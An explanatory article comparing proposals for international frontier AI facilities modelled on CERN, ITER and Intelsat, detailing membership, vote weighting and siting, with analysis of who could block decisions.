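# Proposals for jointly supervised international frontier AI facilities

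## The proposals and the three institutions they copy

A jointly supervised international frontier AI facility, or joint facility, is a site, or a set of sites under one body, where several states together own or supervise the training of the most capable AI systems. None exists yet. Private companies, mostly American or Chinese, train these systems in data centres they own or rent, under the law of the country where each data centre is located. Since 2017, and in detail since 2023, researchers and policy institutes have proposed moving some or all of this training into a shared institution. Their proposals borrow mostly from three organisations: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France; and Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

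### Terms

Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through a network of numbers and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the network does its task well. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why much of the writing on joint facilities concerns locks, guards and encryption. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a job is called inference.

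Frontier training means training models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It takes a great deal of compute, a term for both computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, and says another increase of that size is possible by 2030. He set the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any run had used when he wrote, though any such threshold soon becomes outdated.

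Most of the proposals anticipate artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines it in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can do, and more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI (the Centre for International Governance Innovation), uses the term for human-level performance on most or all cognitive tasks, with no condition about price. An AI could meet the CIGI paper's definition years before it met Forethought's. The difference could matter in law, because Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent terms within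 five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, and leaves an expert committee to decide, if need be, when AGI has arrived.

### How the idea developed

The idea goes back at least to July 2017, when Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote in the New York Times that he envied the physicists at CERN, where thousands of scientists had billions of dollars and shared their results with the world. OpenAI, by comparison, had about fifty people. Marcus wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result held as a public good. He noted that no machine could then read reliably at a sixth-grade level. Language models from corporate laboratories, which he doubted were adequate to the task, have long since passed that level.

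His complaint was about money and organisation. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a May 2022 white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), raised the same concern and argued for a Multilateral AI Research Institute. Danger became central to the argument in 2023. That July, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) asked which jobs in governing AI needed an international body, and sketched four such bodies. One, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would acquire or develop cutting-edge systems and spread access to them, chiefly among societies that commercial developers serve badly. Another, an AI Safety Project, would bring together leading researchers and give them large amounts of compute to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse.

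Ho and ten co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, had reservations about both. They doubted that the Collaborative could distribute powerful general-purpose systems without also spreading dangerous ones. They thought the Safety Project might struggle to get access to the companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from where frontier AI was being built. Designs published from October 2023 onwards have been bolder and more specific. They specify who should join an international body, what it should train and who should control it, rather than considering whether such a body might be useful.

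### Exclusive, allied and catching up

The main designs fall roughly into three kinds, according to the danger they are meant to address: exclusive facilities, American-led allied projects, and partnerships of states that are behind in AI.

An exclusive facility is a joint facility whose members ban frontier training everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the simplest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (October 2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China might champion it with an initial coalition, and every other country could join. It would begin with models of about GPT-4's level and try to build provably safe systems that matched existing capabilities. It would slowly go further if that worked, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. Everyone else could keep narrow AI, such as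 medical imaging or fraud detection, but would give up training runs above a set size, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested limit. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had already taken twenty times that amount, so the limit would have ruled out training runs of a size that companies had completed months earlier.

In CIGI's design, Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI systems into four tiers of risk to global public safety. States may regulate systems of negligible risk as they please, and anyone who develops or uses a system of manageable risk needs a licence. Systems of tolerable risk, the next tier, may exist only inside an international joint laboratory. Nobody may build systems of unacceptable risk until better safeguards appear. If capabilities advance slowly and control techniques improve, few or no models would have to move to the laboratory. If capabilities advance faster than control techniques,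 many of the most advanced systems would have to move there, and the laboratory itself would refrain from training the most powerful models it could. In a later paper, *A Joint International AI Lab* (October 2025), Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy compared this laboratory with a purely American "AGI Manhattan Project" and looked to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, for operating rules.

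The allied projects start from the position of the United States. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote his proposal in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. He wants the United States, its allies and the leading companies to pool money, chips, energy and talent in a public-private partnership that would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. He compares this with a private effort and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to the debate without trying to settle it.

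Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model in March 2025 and published a full design, "Intelsat for AGI", in January 2026. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as important but would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make it easier for China to join later. The United States would hold a bare majority of the votes, too few to decide the largest questions alone, and companies would do the building under contract. Forethought's two main aims are to give the project a monopoly on AGI, at least for a time, so that it can slow down at critical moments, and to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far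 beyond human ability. The facility would be exclusive as well as allied, since members would ban frontier training outside the project.

The remaining proposals are written for countries without a leading developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) starts from the distribution of the world's AI compute, of which the United States controls about 75 per cent, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Its 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, the much-cited Canadian AI researcher, who also signed the paper by Ho and colleagues. They write for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with AI talent and resources, other than the United States and China. They argue that such a country has two bad options. It can rely on foreign models, whose owners may copy its data, worsen the terms or cut it off, or it can limit its use of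 them and fall behind. National champions cost too much for one country to fund and duplicate one another's infrastructure. The economic case for a partnership is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries can share that cost and each pay for its own inference, which costs more as its number of users grows.

*CERN for AI* (2024), by four researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes something similar on a European scale. The European Union would build its own frontier models through an institution whose core mission is trustworthy AI, which the paper describes as an unsolved scientific problem. Like-minded countries outside the Union could join as partners.

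Two well-known designs fit none of these groups well. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and one of Ho's co-authors, imagines a small coalition of companies and countries that grows steadily. The coalition would first design and build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then scale AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute the benefits. He expects it to become the leading developer in time. It would stay ahead of outsiders through superior compute, talent and security, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues rely on a ban.

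In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a top laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that they nickname OpenSeek. Because model weights can be copied at almost no cost, whichever country was ahead could let the other catch up at once by sharing its model, and then neither would gain a decisive military advantage from being first. But each would suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping the better one. A joint laboratory removes this suspicion only as long as it remains the best in the world, which Goldstein and Salib accept. They would fund it heavily with government money to keep it there but propose no ban on rivals, so OpenSeek would have to stay ahead in the race it is meant to end. The two governments would also have to divide inference compute roughly equally, since a shared model is of little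 use to a country that cannot run it at scale.

| Proposal | Date | Purpose | Intended members | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | October 2023 | Develop advanced AI safely in one institution and nowhere else | All states; the US and China as possible champions | Exclusive |
| CIGI's joint lab (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | 2024, October 2025 | House AI that is too risky for licensed developers | A core group at first, eventually all states | Exclusive above a risk threshold |
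| Global "CERN for AI" (Brundage) | 2024 | Secure, then make safe, then scale AI for civilian use | A growing coalition of countries and companies | Mixed |
| European "CERN for AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | 2024 | Trustworthy frontier models and strategic autonomy for Europe | EU states, with like-minded partners | States that are behind |
| OpenSeek (Goldstein and Salib) | April 2025 | End the US-China race by sharing the best model | The US and China | Mixed |
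| Allied public-private partnership (Belfield) | Written 2024, posted July 2025 | Frontier AI with a clear lead and wider legitimacy | The US, its allies and companies | US-led allied |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | November 2025 | Sovereignty and competitiveness for mid-sized economies | Bridge powers | States that are behind |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | March 2025, January 2026 | Temporary monopoly on AGI without control by one country | Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany; others may join | US-led allied and exclusive |

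These aims conflict. A successful bridge-power partnership would add a frontier developer, while an exclusive facility is meant to reduce the number to one. But a rival project can also be a bargaining tool. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI", a joint project among democracies other than the United States, as one of the threats those countries could use to win a place in an American-led project. Belfield similarly treats a joint project without the United States as clearly second best for the allies, but credible enough to give them some leverage. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership for its own sake, though they also expect its models to provide leverage in later negotiations.

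### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

CERN is the most popular label in this literature and the least informative, because proposals use it for very different institutions. Marcus used CERN as a model for open research on language. Ho and colleagues explicitly based their AI Safety Project on CERN and ITER, but it would study models that leading developers agreed to make available rather than train frontier models itself. It also need not be an intergovernmental body. They based the Collaborative, which might develop frontier systems, on the vaccine alliance Gavi and the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Centre for Future Generations uses the CERN name for a European institution that would train frontier models, and Brundage uses it for a worldwide one that would take AI past human level.

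A politician who endorses a CERN for AI commits to very little. Brundage himself lists what the phrase leaves open, including the body's goals, how many countries would join and which ones, its legal status, whether it would replace private developers or work alongside them, and who could sell what it invents. He says the idea has a low "policy readiness level" and that he may stop using the term.

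Some authors think the comparison also misleads. Belfield accepts the economic argument that physics experiments outgrew the budgets of single scientists, then universities, then small European countries, and that AI training has followed the same path. But CERN, ITER and the International Space Station can include adversaries because they are scientific projects with little military significance. Frontier AI is arguably a strategic asset, and the risk of espionage is very high. He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, and finds a better analogy in the F-35 fighter. The United States leads that programme, and its allies' contributions determine how much technology they receive, which subcontracts they may bid for and how soon they get their aircraft. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

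Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER as precedents for an exclusive facility because both concentrate a technology in one place. But the two organisations are precedents only for concentration driven by cost. CERN's members never outlawed other accelerators. Germany, a member from the start, ran its own large collider in Hamburg until 2007. China and South Korea operate their own fusion machines while contributing to ITER. CERN and ITER show that states will share a machine too expensive to build alone, but not that they will forbid everyone, themselves included, to build another.

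### CERN, ITER and Intelsat

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and the organisation was established in September 1954. It had 25 member states in 2025. Its purpose is fundamental research in particle physics. The convention bars it from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. Few designers of an AGI project would accept these two conditions unchanged. CERN runs a chain of particle accelerators on the French-Swiss border outside Geneva. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

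China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed ITER's founding agreement in November 2006, and the organisation formally began work in October 2007. Its purpose is to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can be a practical source of energy. Its reactor, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber known as a tokamak, is still under construction at Saint-Paul-lès-Durance in Provence, and the schedule that ITER announced in 2024 puts the start of research operations in 2034. Anyone who hopes to bring the United States and China into one AI laboratory can cite ITER as proof that they have shared a major technical project before, though its slow progress is much less encouraging.

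The United States and a small group of mostly Western partners created Intelsat in August 1964, under interim agreements, to provide a single worldwide system of commercial communications satellites. It launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in 1965. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973, and membership eventually passed a hundred countries. The members turned it into a private company in 2001, and the Luxembourg satellite operator SES bought that company in 2025. Forethought concludes from Intelsat's early years that a small group can reach agreement quickly and invite others in afterwards. Intelsat is closer to a joint AI facility than CERN or ITER in that governments and companies wanted to buy and use its product straight away.

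### Where governments stand

No government had publicly adopted any of these designs by early December 2026. They come from universities, think tanks and individuals. The Blueprint signatory with the closest link to high office is K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the government of India.

The European Union has probably gone furthest in assembling the resources for a joint facility. Belfield noted in 2024 that the European Commission was reportedly considering a large AI research programme explicitly inspired by CERN. The Union has since backed a network of public "AI Factories" and plans for five Gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. However, these computing sites can serve many users without ever training a joint frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues count them as capacity that a multinational partnership could coordinate if one were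 founded.

No one has taken up these plans, partly because they are incomplete. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address the politics of a moratorium. Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to support is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states, and he offers his own as one sketch. Forethought expects many of the specifics in its draft treaty to be wrong, but published it as work in progress so that leaders would have a design available if some event suddenly changed political opinion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead argues in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* (2025) for leaving development to one or more companies with shareholders in many countries, under stronger corporate governance and a public regulatory framework. He considers this more practical than anything modelled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close.

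## How the body is founded, who joins and how votes are weighted

Before a joint facility can train anything, a group of states must agree on a founding text, who may sign it and how much each signatory's vote counts. Forethought's draft treaty covers all three in unusual detail and borrows heavily from Intelsat. Intelsat's founders wrote exact voting numbers into their text, so readers can work out which of America's allies could have blocked which decisions.

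### How Intelsat began

The United States began at home, where Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a privately owned American company, was formed under the act on 1 February 1963. According to its fifteenth-anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978), the company's task was to work with organisations in other countries to set up a worldwide commercial satellite system as quickly as practicable.

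Nineteen countries sent representatives to a conference in July 1964. Eleven of them, by the count in *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), signed the interim agreements in Washington on 20 August. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the two agreements. Governments signed the main agreement, which created a governing committee. The Special Agreement dealt with money and contracts, and each government could either sign it or name a telecommunications operator to sign instead. Britain and West Germany named their postal authorities, and the United States named COMSAT. The main agreement needed only two governments' signatures to take effect, so it came into force the day it opened for signature. Governments that still needed approval at home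 could apply it provisionally.

The negotiators moved quickly partly because there were few of them. Nineteen countries could settle their shares in advance and attach the list to the treaty, and latecomers had to accept a text they had not written. The negotiators also put off the hardest question, whether Intelsat should become a permanent organisation with a general conference and an international staff or remain a consortium managed by COMSAT. The governing committee had to report on this by 1 January 1969, and the members hoped to have permanent terms in force a year later. The permanent agreement took effect three years after that target, on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*.

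The United States had no need to hurry, since the interim terms stayed in force until something replaced them. It could also have vetoed the replacement, which required approval from two-thirds of the member states, holding at least two-thirds of the shares. Even so, it made substantial concessions in the permanent agreement, which capped each member at 40 per cent of the votes on the board, gave every government one vote in a new assembly, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. In the 1980s the United States went further and let American competitors challenge Intelsat's near-monopoly.

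Forethought copies this sequence, with a quick interim treaty among a few states and permanent terms later. The analogy is weakest on the renegotiation. Intelsat's members launched satellites between 1964 and 1973, and the United States still needed the others at the end of that period because an international call has to come down at another country's earth station. Under Forethought's draft, the permanent terms could wait until five years after AGI arrives, when whoever controlled the system might need very little from its partners. The draft also has no default if the deadline passes without agreement. Allies that accept a weak position in the interim treaty may therefore never get a real chance to improve it, so the first voting rules would matter much more than they did for satellites.

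### Who could block what in 1964

Each member of Intelsat's governing committee had as many votes as its quota, the percentage of the system's costs that it paid. The quotas in August 1964 were:

| Member | Quota (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
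| Ten smaller European members together | 5.7 |

A member needed 1.5 per cent for a seat of its own, and members with less had to combine to get one. Denmark, Norway and Sweden together had exactly 1.5 per cent, as did Spain and Portugal together.

Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone. It needed other members' support on fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the main budget headings, large contracts, launches, prices and the quotas of new members. The committee could approve these only with votes that exceeded the largest member's own by at least 12.5 points.

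In 1964 that meant 73.5 votes. The eighteen members other than the United States held 39 votes between them, so they could block a decision only if members with more than 26.5 votes refused together. Britain, France and West Germany had 20.6, which was too few. The European members together had 30.5, which was enough, leaving only Canada, Australia and Japan, with 8.5 votes, to support the United States.

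But if sixty days passed without a decision, the required margin on some of these matters dropped from 12.5 points to 8.5. The lower margin applied to the type of satellite for the first global system and, in the early phases of the programme, to particular budget headings, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes. A united Europe could therefore delay such a decision for two months but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States, whether or not the negotiators chose the number for that reason. Europe could not have blocked the decision by walking out either, because the committee had a quorum as long as members other than the United States with a combined 8.5 votes attended.

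New members could weaken the Europeans further. As countries joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total. That limit kept the American share at 50.6 per cent or more, still a majority, while Europe's could have fallen to 25.3 per cent. Europe would have lost its joint veto well before then, once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, because they could have combined with Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 points. Europe's best protection was that newcomers' quotas were among the fourteen listed matters, so it could have vetoed any quota that would have ended its joint veto.

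### Forethought's shares

Forethought wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States, so that they bargain as a group. The coalition would then make a deal with the United States and invite everyone else to join. Votes would be weighted by equity, as in Intelsat. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent in proportions that Forethought does not specify.

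Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without the project's permission and have not attacked its members. Half of this would be split equally among them and half in proportion to population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, though companies would get no votes. A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board of governors. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 per cent and no seat.

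Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. In the draft treaty, these include which company builds AGI, what constraints to place on the values AGI is trained to follow, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether a country is in good standing, and any amendment to the treaty.

The effect of this rule depends on which shares the members count, and Forethought does not specify which. It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would carry votes, since those countries need not be members.

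| Shares that count towards two-thirds | United States | Other founders | What the United States still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity, including shares without votes | 52.0% | 15.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 16.7% | 8.9 points |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 19.5% | Nothing |
| The founders' shares only | 77.6% | 22.4% | Nothing |

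The same division of equity could give nearly every ally a veto or leave all of them without one, depending on whether a major decision needs two-thirds of all equity or two-thirds of the shares that carry votes. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and the countries in good standing have no votes, the United States and the other founders hold 67 per cent of all equity. That is just enough for a major decision, so any ally with more than about a third of a percentage point could veto it. If only voting shares count, the United States has 77.6 per cent and can pass the decision alone. Giving votes to the countries in good standing would reduce its share to 67.5 per cent, which is still enough.

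If the countries in good standing had no votes, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes by itself once companies had bought 12 of the 23 percentage points for sale, even if voting states bought the rest. It might also start with two-thirds, because Forethought wants to sell the 23 per cent gradually to pay for successive training runs, and nobody would hold those votes until the first sale.

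The allies would not be much safer if other states bought the shares. The United States would then need at most 14.7 more points, which it could get from the buyers without any founder's consent. Europe faced the same problem in 1964 when newcomers joined Intelsat.

Forethought's main text addresses this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision, however the members counted the equity. (Forethought applies the same fraction to unlocking the model weights.) But the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so governments that adopted it as written could let the United States amend the treaty alone.

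Intelsat's formula would also help. It required a margin above the largest member's vote, so that member would need partners however the count changed. With the United States at 67.5 per cent, a 12.5-point margin would put the threshold at 80 per cent. The founders' test would still protect the allies better, because under Intelsat's formula the United States could choose whichever partners were easiest to win over. Neither rule would let the other members act without the United States, which would hold more than a third of the votes under every count.

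### Voting at CERN and ITER

The UK Treaty Series' *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), which reproduces the 1953 text, gives each CERN member state one vote in the council, regardless of size. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions. Two-thirds of all the members must agree to appoint the director or set the scale of contributions, and every member must agree before a new state can join or an amendment can take effect. A state that falls roughly two years behind with its payments loses its vote, unless the council excuses it.

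Each state had one vote, and none had to pay more than 25 per cent of the cost of the basic programme, so no single government could claim to be bearing most of the cost. In the version in force since 1971, which appears in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each state still has one vote, but the council sets the ceiling for each programme and the budget requires a two-thirds majority.

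CERN also began with a provisional body, a council that eleven governments created in February 1952 to plan the laboratory. But its treaty had stricter conditions for taking effect than Intelsat's. Seven states had to ratify it, including Switzerland as the host, and together they had to account for at least 75 per cent of the contributions. Meeting these conditions took almost fifteen months from signature.

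ITER's rules fall between these two. Its members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote with weights that reflect their contributions, according to the clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. Some issues require unanimity, and decisions on public health, safety and environmental protection need the host's agreement. New members also need the council's unanimous approval, according to ITER's *Status of Organization*. Europe bears about 45 per cent of the construction costs and each of the other six members about 9 per cent, so if votes were weighted in those proportions, even Europe would not have a majority.

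It would be hard to persuade the United States to accept one vote per state, because any five allies among Forethought's nine founders could outvote the country that supplied most of the money. Forethought defends the 52 per cent American share on grounds of feasibility, arguing that the United States already dominates AI and that the most likely alternative to an international project is American control without any partners. That is a reasonable argument for a large American share, but not necessarily for a majority. The United States accepted a 40 per cent limit in Intelsat's permanent agreement, though only after nine years in a much stronger position.

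### Who may join

The proposals differ most in how they choose their first members. MAGIC would be open to every country. Its worldwide ban more or less requires this, since a single large country outside could defeat the ban. Neither superpower would be a founder of the bridge-power partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose. The partnership needs enough money and talent to build a competitive model, and could succeed with a modest number of members.

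*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to the Centre for Future Generations' earlier paper, has the most developed membership rules outside Forethought's plan. The founders would be the European Union's member states, the other European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The paper includes the last three for their AI talent, money and existing ties to EU research programmes. Including them from the start would also test the admission rules and set a precedent for later applicants.

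Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can set up under its existing treaties to run research programmes. Avoiding a new treaty could save years of ratification. However, the facility would be established under EU law, which might make founders outside the EU uncomfortable.

Later members could join at one of two levels. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would work only on less sensitive research and on products that run in the cloud. An existing member would act as "champion" for each applicant and handle the early talks, a method that Petropoulos and colleagues take from a digital trade agreement involving Singapore. They also want clear rules for suspending or expelling members, for instance after an unauthorised transfer of technology.

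Each full member would send one political representative to the governing board. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists because AI is already political, and they think an officially neutral board would only invite covert influence. Votes could depend partly on investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions and perhaps a tie-breaking seat for the European Commission. Admission rules and other strategic changes could require supermajorities of both the full membership and the founders, similar to Forethought's double test. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the thresholds and the weight of investment to negotiation, so nobody can yet calculate which members could block others.

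### Whether China should be a founder

Goldstein and Salib make the most direct case for including China at the start. In a race for decisive military technology, a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent. The two governments could not easily agree to stop, because giving up frontier AI would also mean giving up medical discoveries and economic growth, whereas giving up missiles frees money for schools and hospitals. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both countries to have the best model at the same time. Researchers in a joint laboratory would inevitably learn each other's methods, which would serve this aim. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, so the two governments would not have to agree on the model's political values.

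Goldstein and Salib propose no voting rule for their laboratory. Its two equal partners would have to agree on nearly every decision. They can deadlock over any serious question, such as whether a new model is safe enough to train, whereas ITER's seven members can form majorities.

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. It also prefers a coalition of democracies on principle. It argues that leaders who want to become dictators are fairly unusual in democracies, and that partner countries that fear losing power to one another will insist on checks. Belfield's concern about espionage also supports leaving China out. Forethought considers China's likely absence a drawback, since it could lead to racing or conflict, and wants China to join later.

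If China joined later, it could buy at most the 23 per cent that is for sale. That is less than the third it would need to block a major decision alone, and it would have no say in the vote among founders. The founding members could also refuse to admit it. If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would receive a share of the equity set aside for countries in good standing. With about a sixth of the world's population, it could expect a little under 1 per cent of the total. It would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

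That is a poor offer for the country with the second-largest share of the world's AI compute. It would have to give up its own frontier models and trust a promise from a bloc that was trying to build superintelligence. Intelsat's history suggests that a rival power may decline to join. Its agreement was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, including the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government stayed out and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. Intersputnik did little harm, but a second AGI project would bring back the race that Forethought's monopoly is supposed to prevent.

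Goldstein and Salib are probably right that China would see an allied monopoly as a threat, and Forethought is probably right that the United States would not accept China as a founder. If both are right, the terms for countries outside the founding group need far more work. For example, the treaty in Forethought's proposal could guarantee China a block of votes if it stopped frontier training and accepted inspection.

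### Frazier's objection

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), law professor Kevin Frazier doubts that states could found a CERN for AI, which he envisions as a body that would study AI's risks without training frontier models. He thinks CERN's founders had advantages that nobody has now. Enthusiasm for international institutions was at its height after the Second World War, and about a dozen neighbouring countries with similar values and ambitions took part. They agreed on a narrow purpose, pure physics, and excluded military and commercial work, which spared them quarrels over secrets and revenue. Several later closed their national physics laboratories and moved the money and people to CERN.

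Frazier finds none of this in AI. Governments see AI as central to their security and economies, and many want to lead in it. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Even close allies limit their cooperation, and he notes that American law keeps Japanese nationals out of sensitive US-sponsored research. He also doubts that governments would give scientists as much freedom as CERN's members did. He thinks a more realistic option is an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews existing research and needs much less money.

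A facility that trains frontier models would require states to share far more sensitive material, which could strengthen Frazier's argument, but it would also give them more in return. Members could use and sell a frontier model, whereas risk research is, as Frazier points out, a public good that each state would like others to pay for.

CERN's founding also involved delay and disagreement. In an essay on the laboratory's origins, Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the first public proposal in December 1949 to ratification. Niels Bohr doubted the plan was feasible, and the British questioned the cost. The American physicist Isidor Rabi promoted it at UNESCO. According to Seifert, he did so because a shared laboratory without reactors would help stabilise Western Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Seifert describes his own essay as close to propaganda and a patchwork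 of inferences, so his account of American motives needs caution. The delays and doubts are easier to accept, and they suggest the founders had to build much of the unity Frazier describes.

ITER and Intelsat provide a better reply to Frazier. The United States, China and Russia were among the parties to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), sixty years after the Second World War and without common values or a shared region. Intelsat's founders built a commercial system rather than a purely scientific one, during the Cold War, with very unequal votes and an American company in charge. So Frazier's conditions may be necessary for a laboratory like CERN, where members have equal votes and scientists have wide freedom, but states have founded other kinds of joint body without them.

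His point about sharing resources is harder to answer. Fusion power was decades away when ITER's members signed, so none of them was giving up an advantage it already had. The United States did have a lead in satellites in 1964, but it shared the system because international calls needed partners at the other end. In AI, the allies' comparable leverage would be their role in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential parts. Forethought suggests that these countries could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China unless the United States gave them a place in the project. It admits that such threats seem very unlikely today, and expects them to become plausible only if governments come to believe that AGI is close.

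## Where the facility would stand

The government hosting a data centre could cut its power or send in troops, even if the founding treaty limits that government's votes. The choice of site therefore affects the balance of power among the members as well as the cost of electricity. Some proposals would use one neutral site, others would split the computers between the United States and its partners, and others would link data centres that the members already have or plan to build.

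### What the proposals ask for

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to occupy a single secure facility in a politically and geographically neutral place. They suggest a country like Singapore, for its technological expertise, technocratic government, stability and strong relations with both the United States and China. A neutral host makes sense because both superpowers are supposed to join, and neither would readily put the world's only advanced AI laboratory in the other's territory. But the paper argues for Singapore only in a footnote, which gives no figures for power, land or chips.

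The MAGIC proposal's fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The proposal acknowledges that centralisation could slow safety research by narrowing the range of approaches, but also that a network would be harder to secure and control. It accepts that researchers could work remotely instead of moving to one place. Remote work fits badly with MAGIC's rule that its sensitive computers have no connection to outside networks. Each laboratory would need its own isolated computers, or MAGIC would have to relax the rule.

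Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding states. The American half is meant to make the project attractive to the United States. Electricity there is also generally cheaper than in the other likely founding countries, and supply is easier to expand. Forethought worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI, and it relies mainly on shutdown switches and divided encryption keys to prevent this. Placing half the compute abroad would also help, since the other states would keep those machines if the United States seized the rest.

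Forethought's summary spreads the data centres across the founding countries, but the draft treaty would allow all of the second half of the compute to go to a single founder, such as Canada. Eight governments could compete for it, and the draft has no procedure for choosing between them. The draft also divides the total compute without regulating the size of each site, so the United States could have the only campus large enough for the biggest training runs.

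The bridge-power partnership proposed by Abecassis and colleagues would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state, so that enough leading researchers work together. It would also pool existing and planned computers, starting with public machines such as Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 AI chips. The partnership could rent foreign compute at first but should minimise its use of machines located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. Foreign compute would bring back the dependence the partnership is meant to end, and a provider could tamper with the models.

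The ownership rule may be harder to meet than the location rule. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, warned in a March 2026 letter that non-European cloud companies could dominate the consortia that build and run the European Union's planned AI Gigafactories. It argued that Europe would then spend billions reinforcing its existing dependence.

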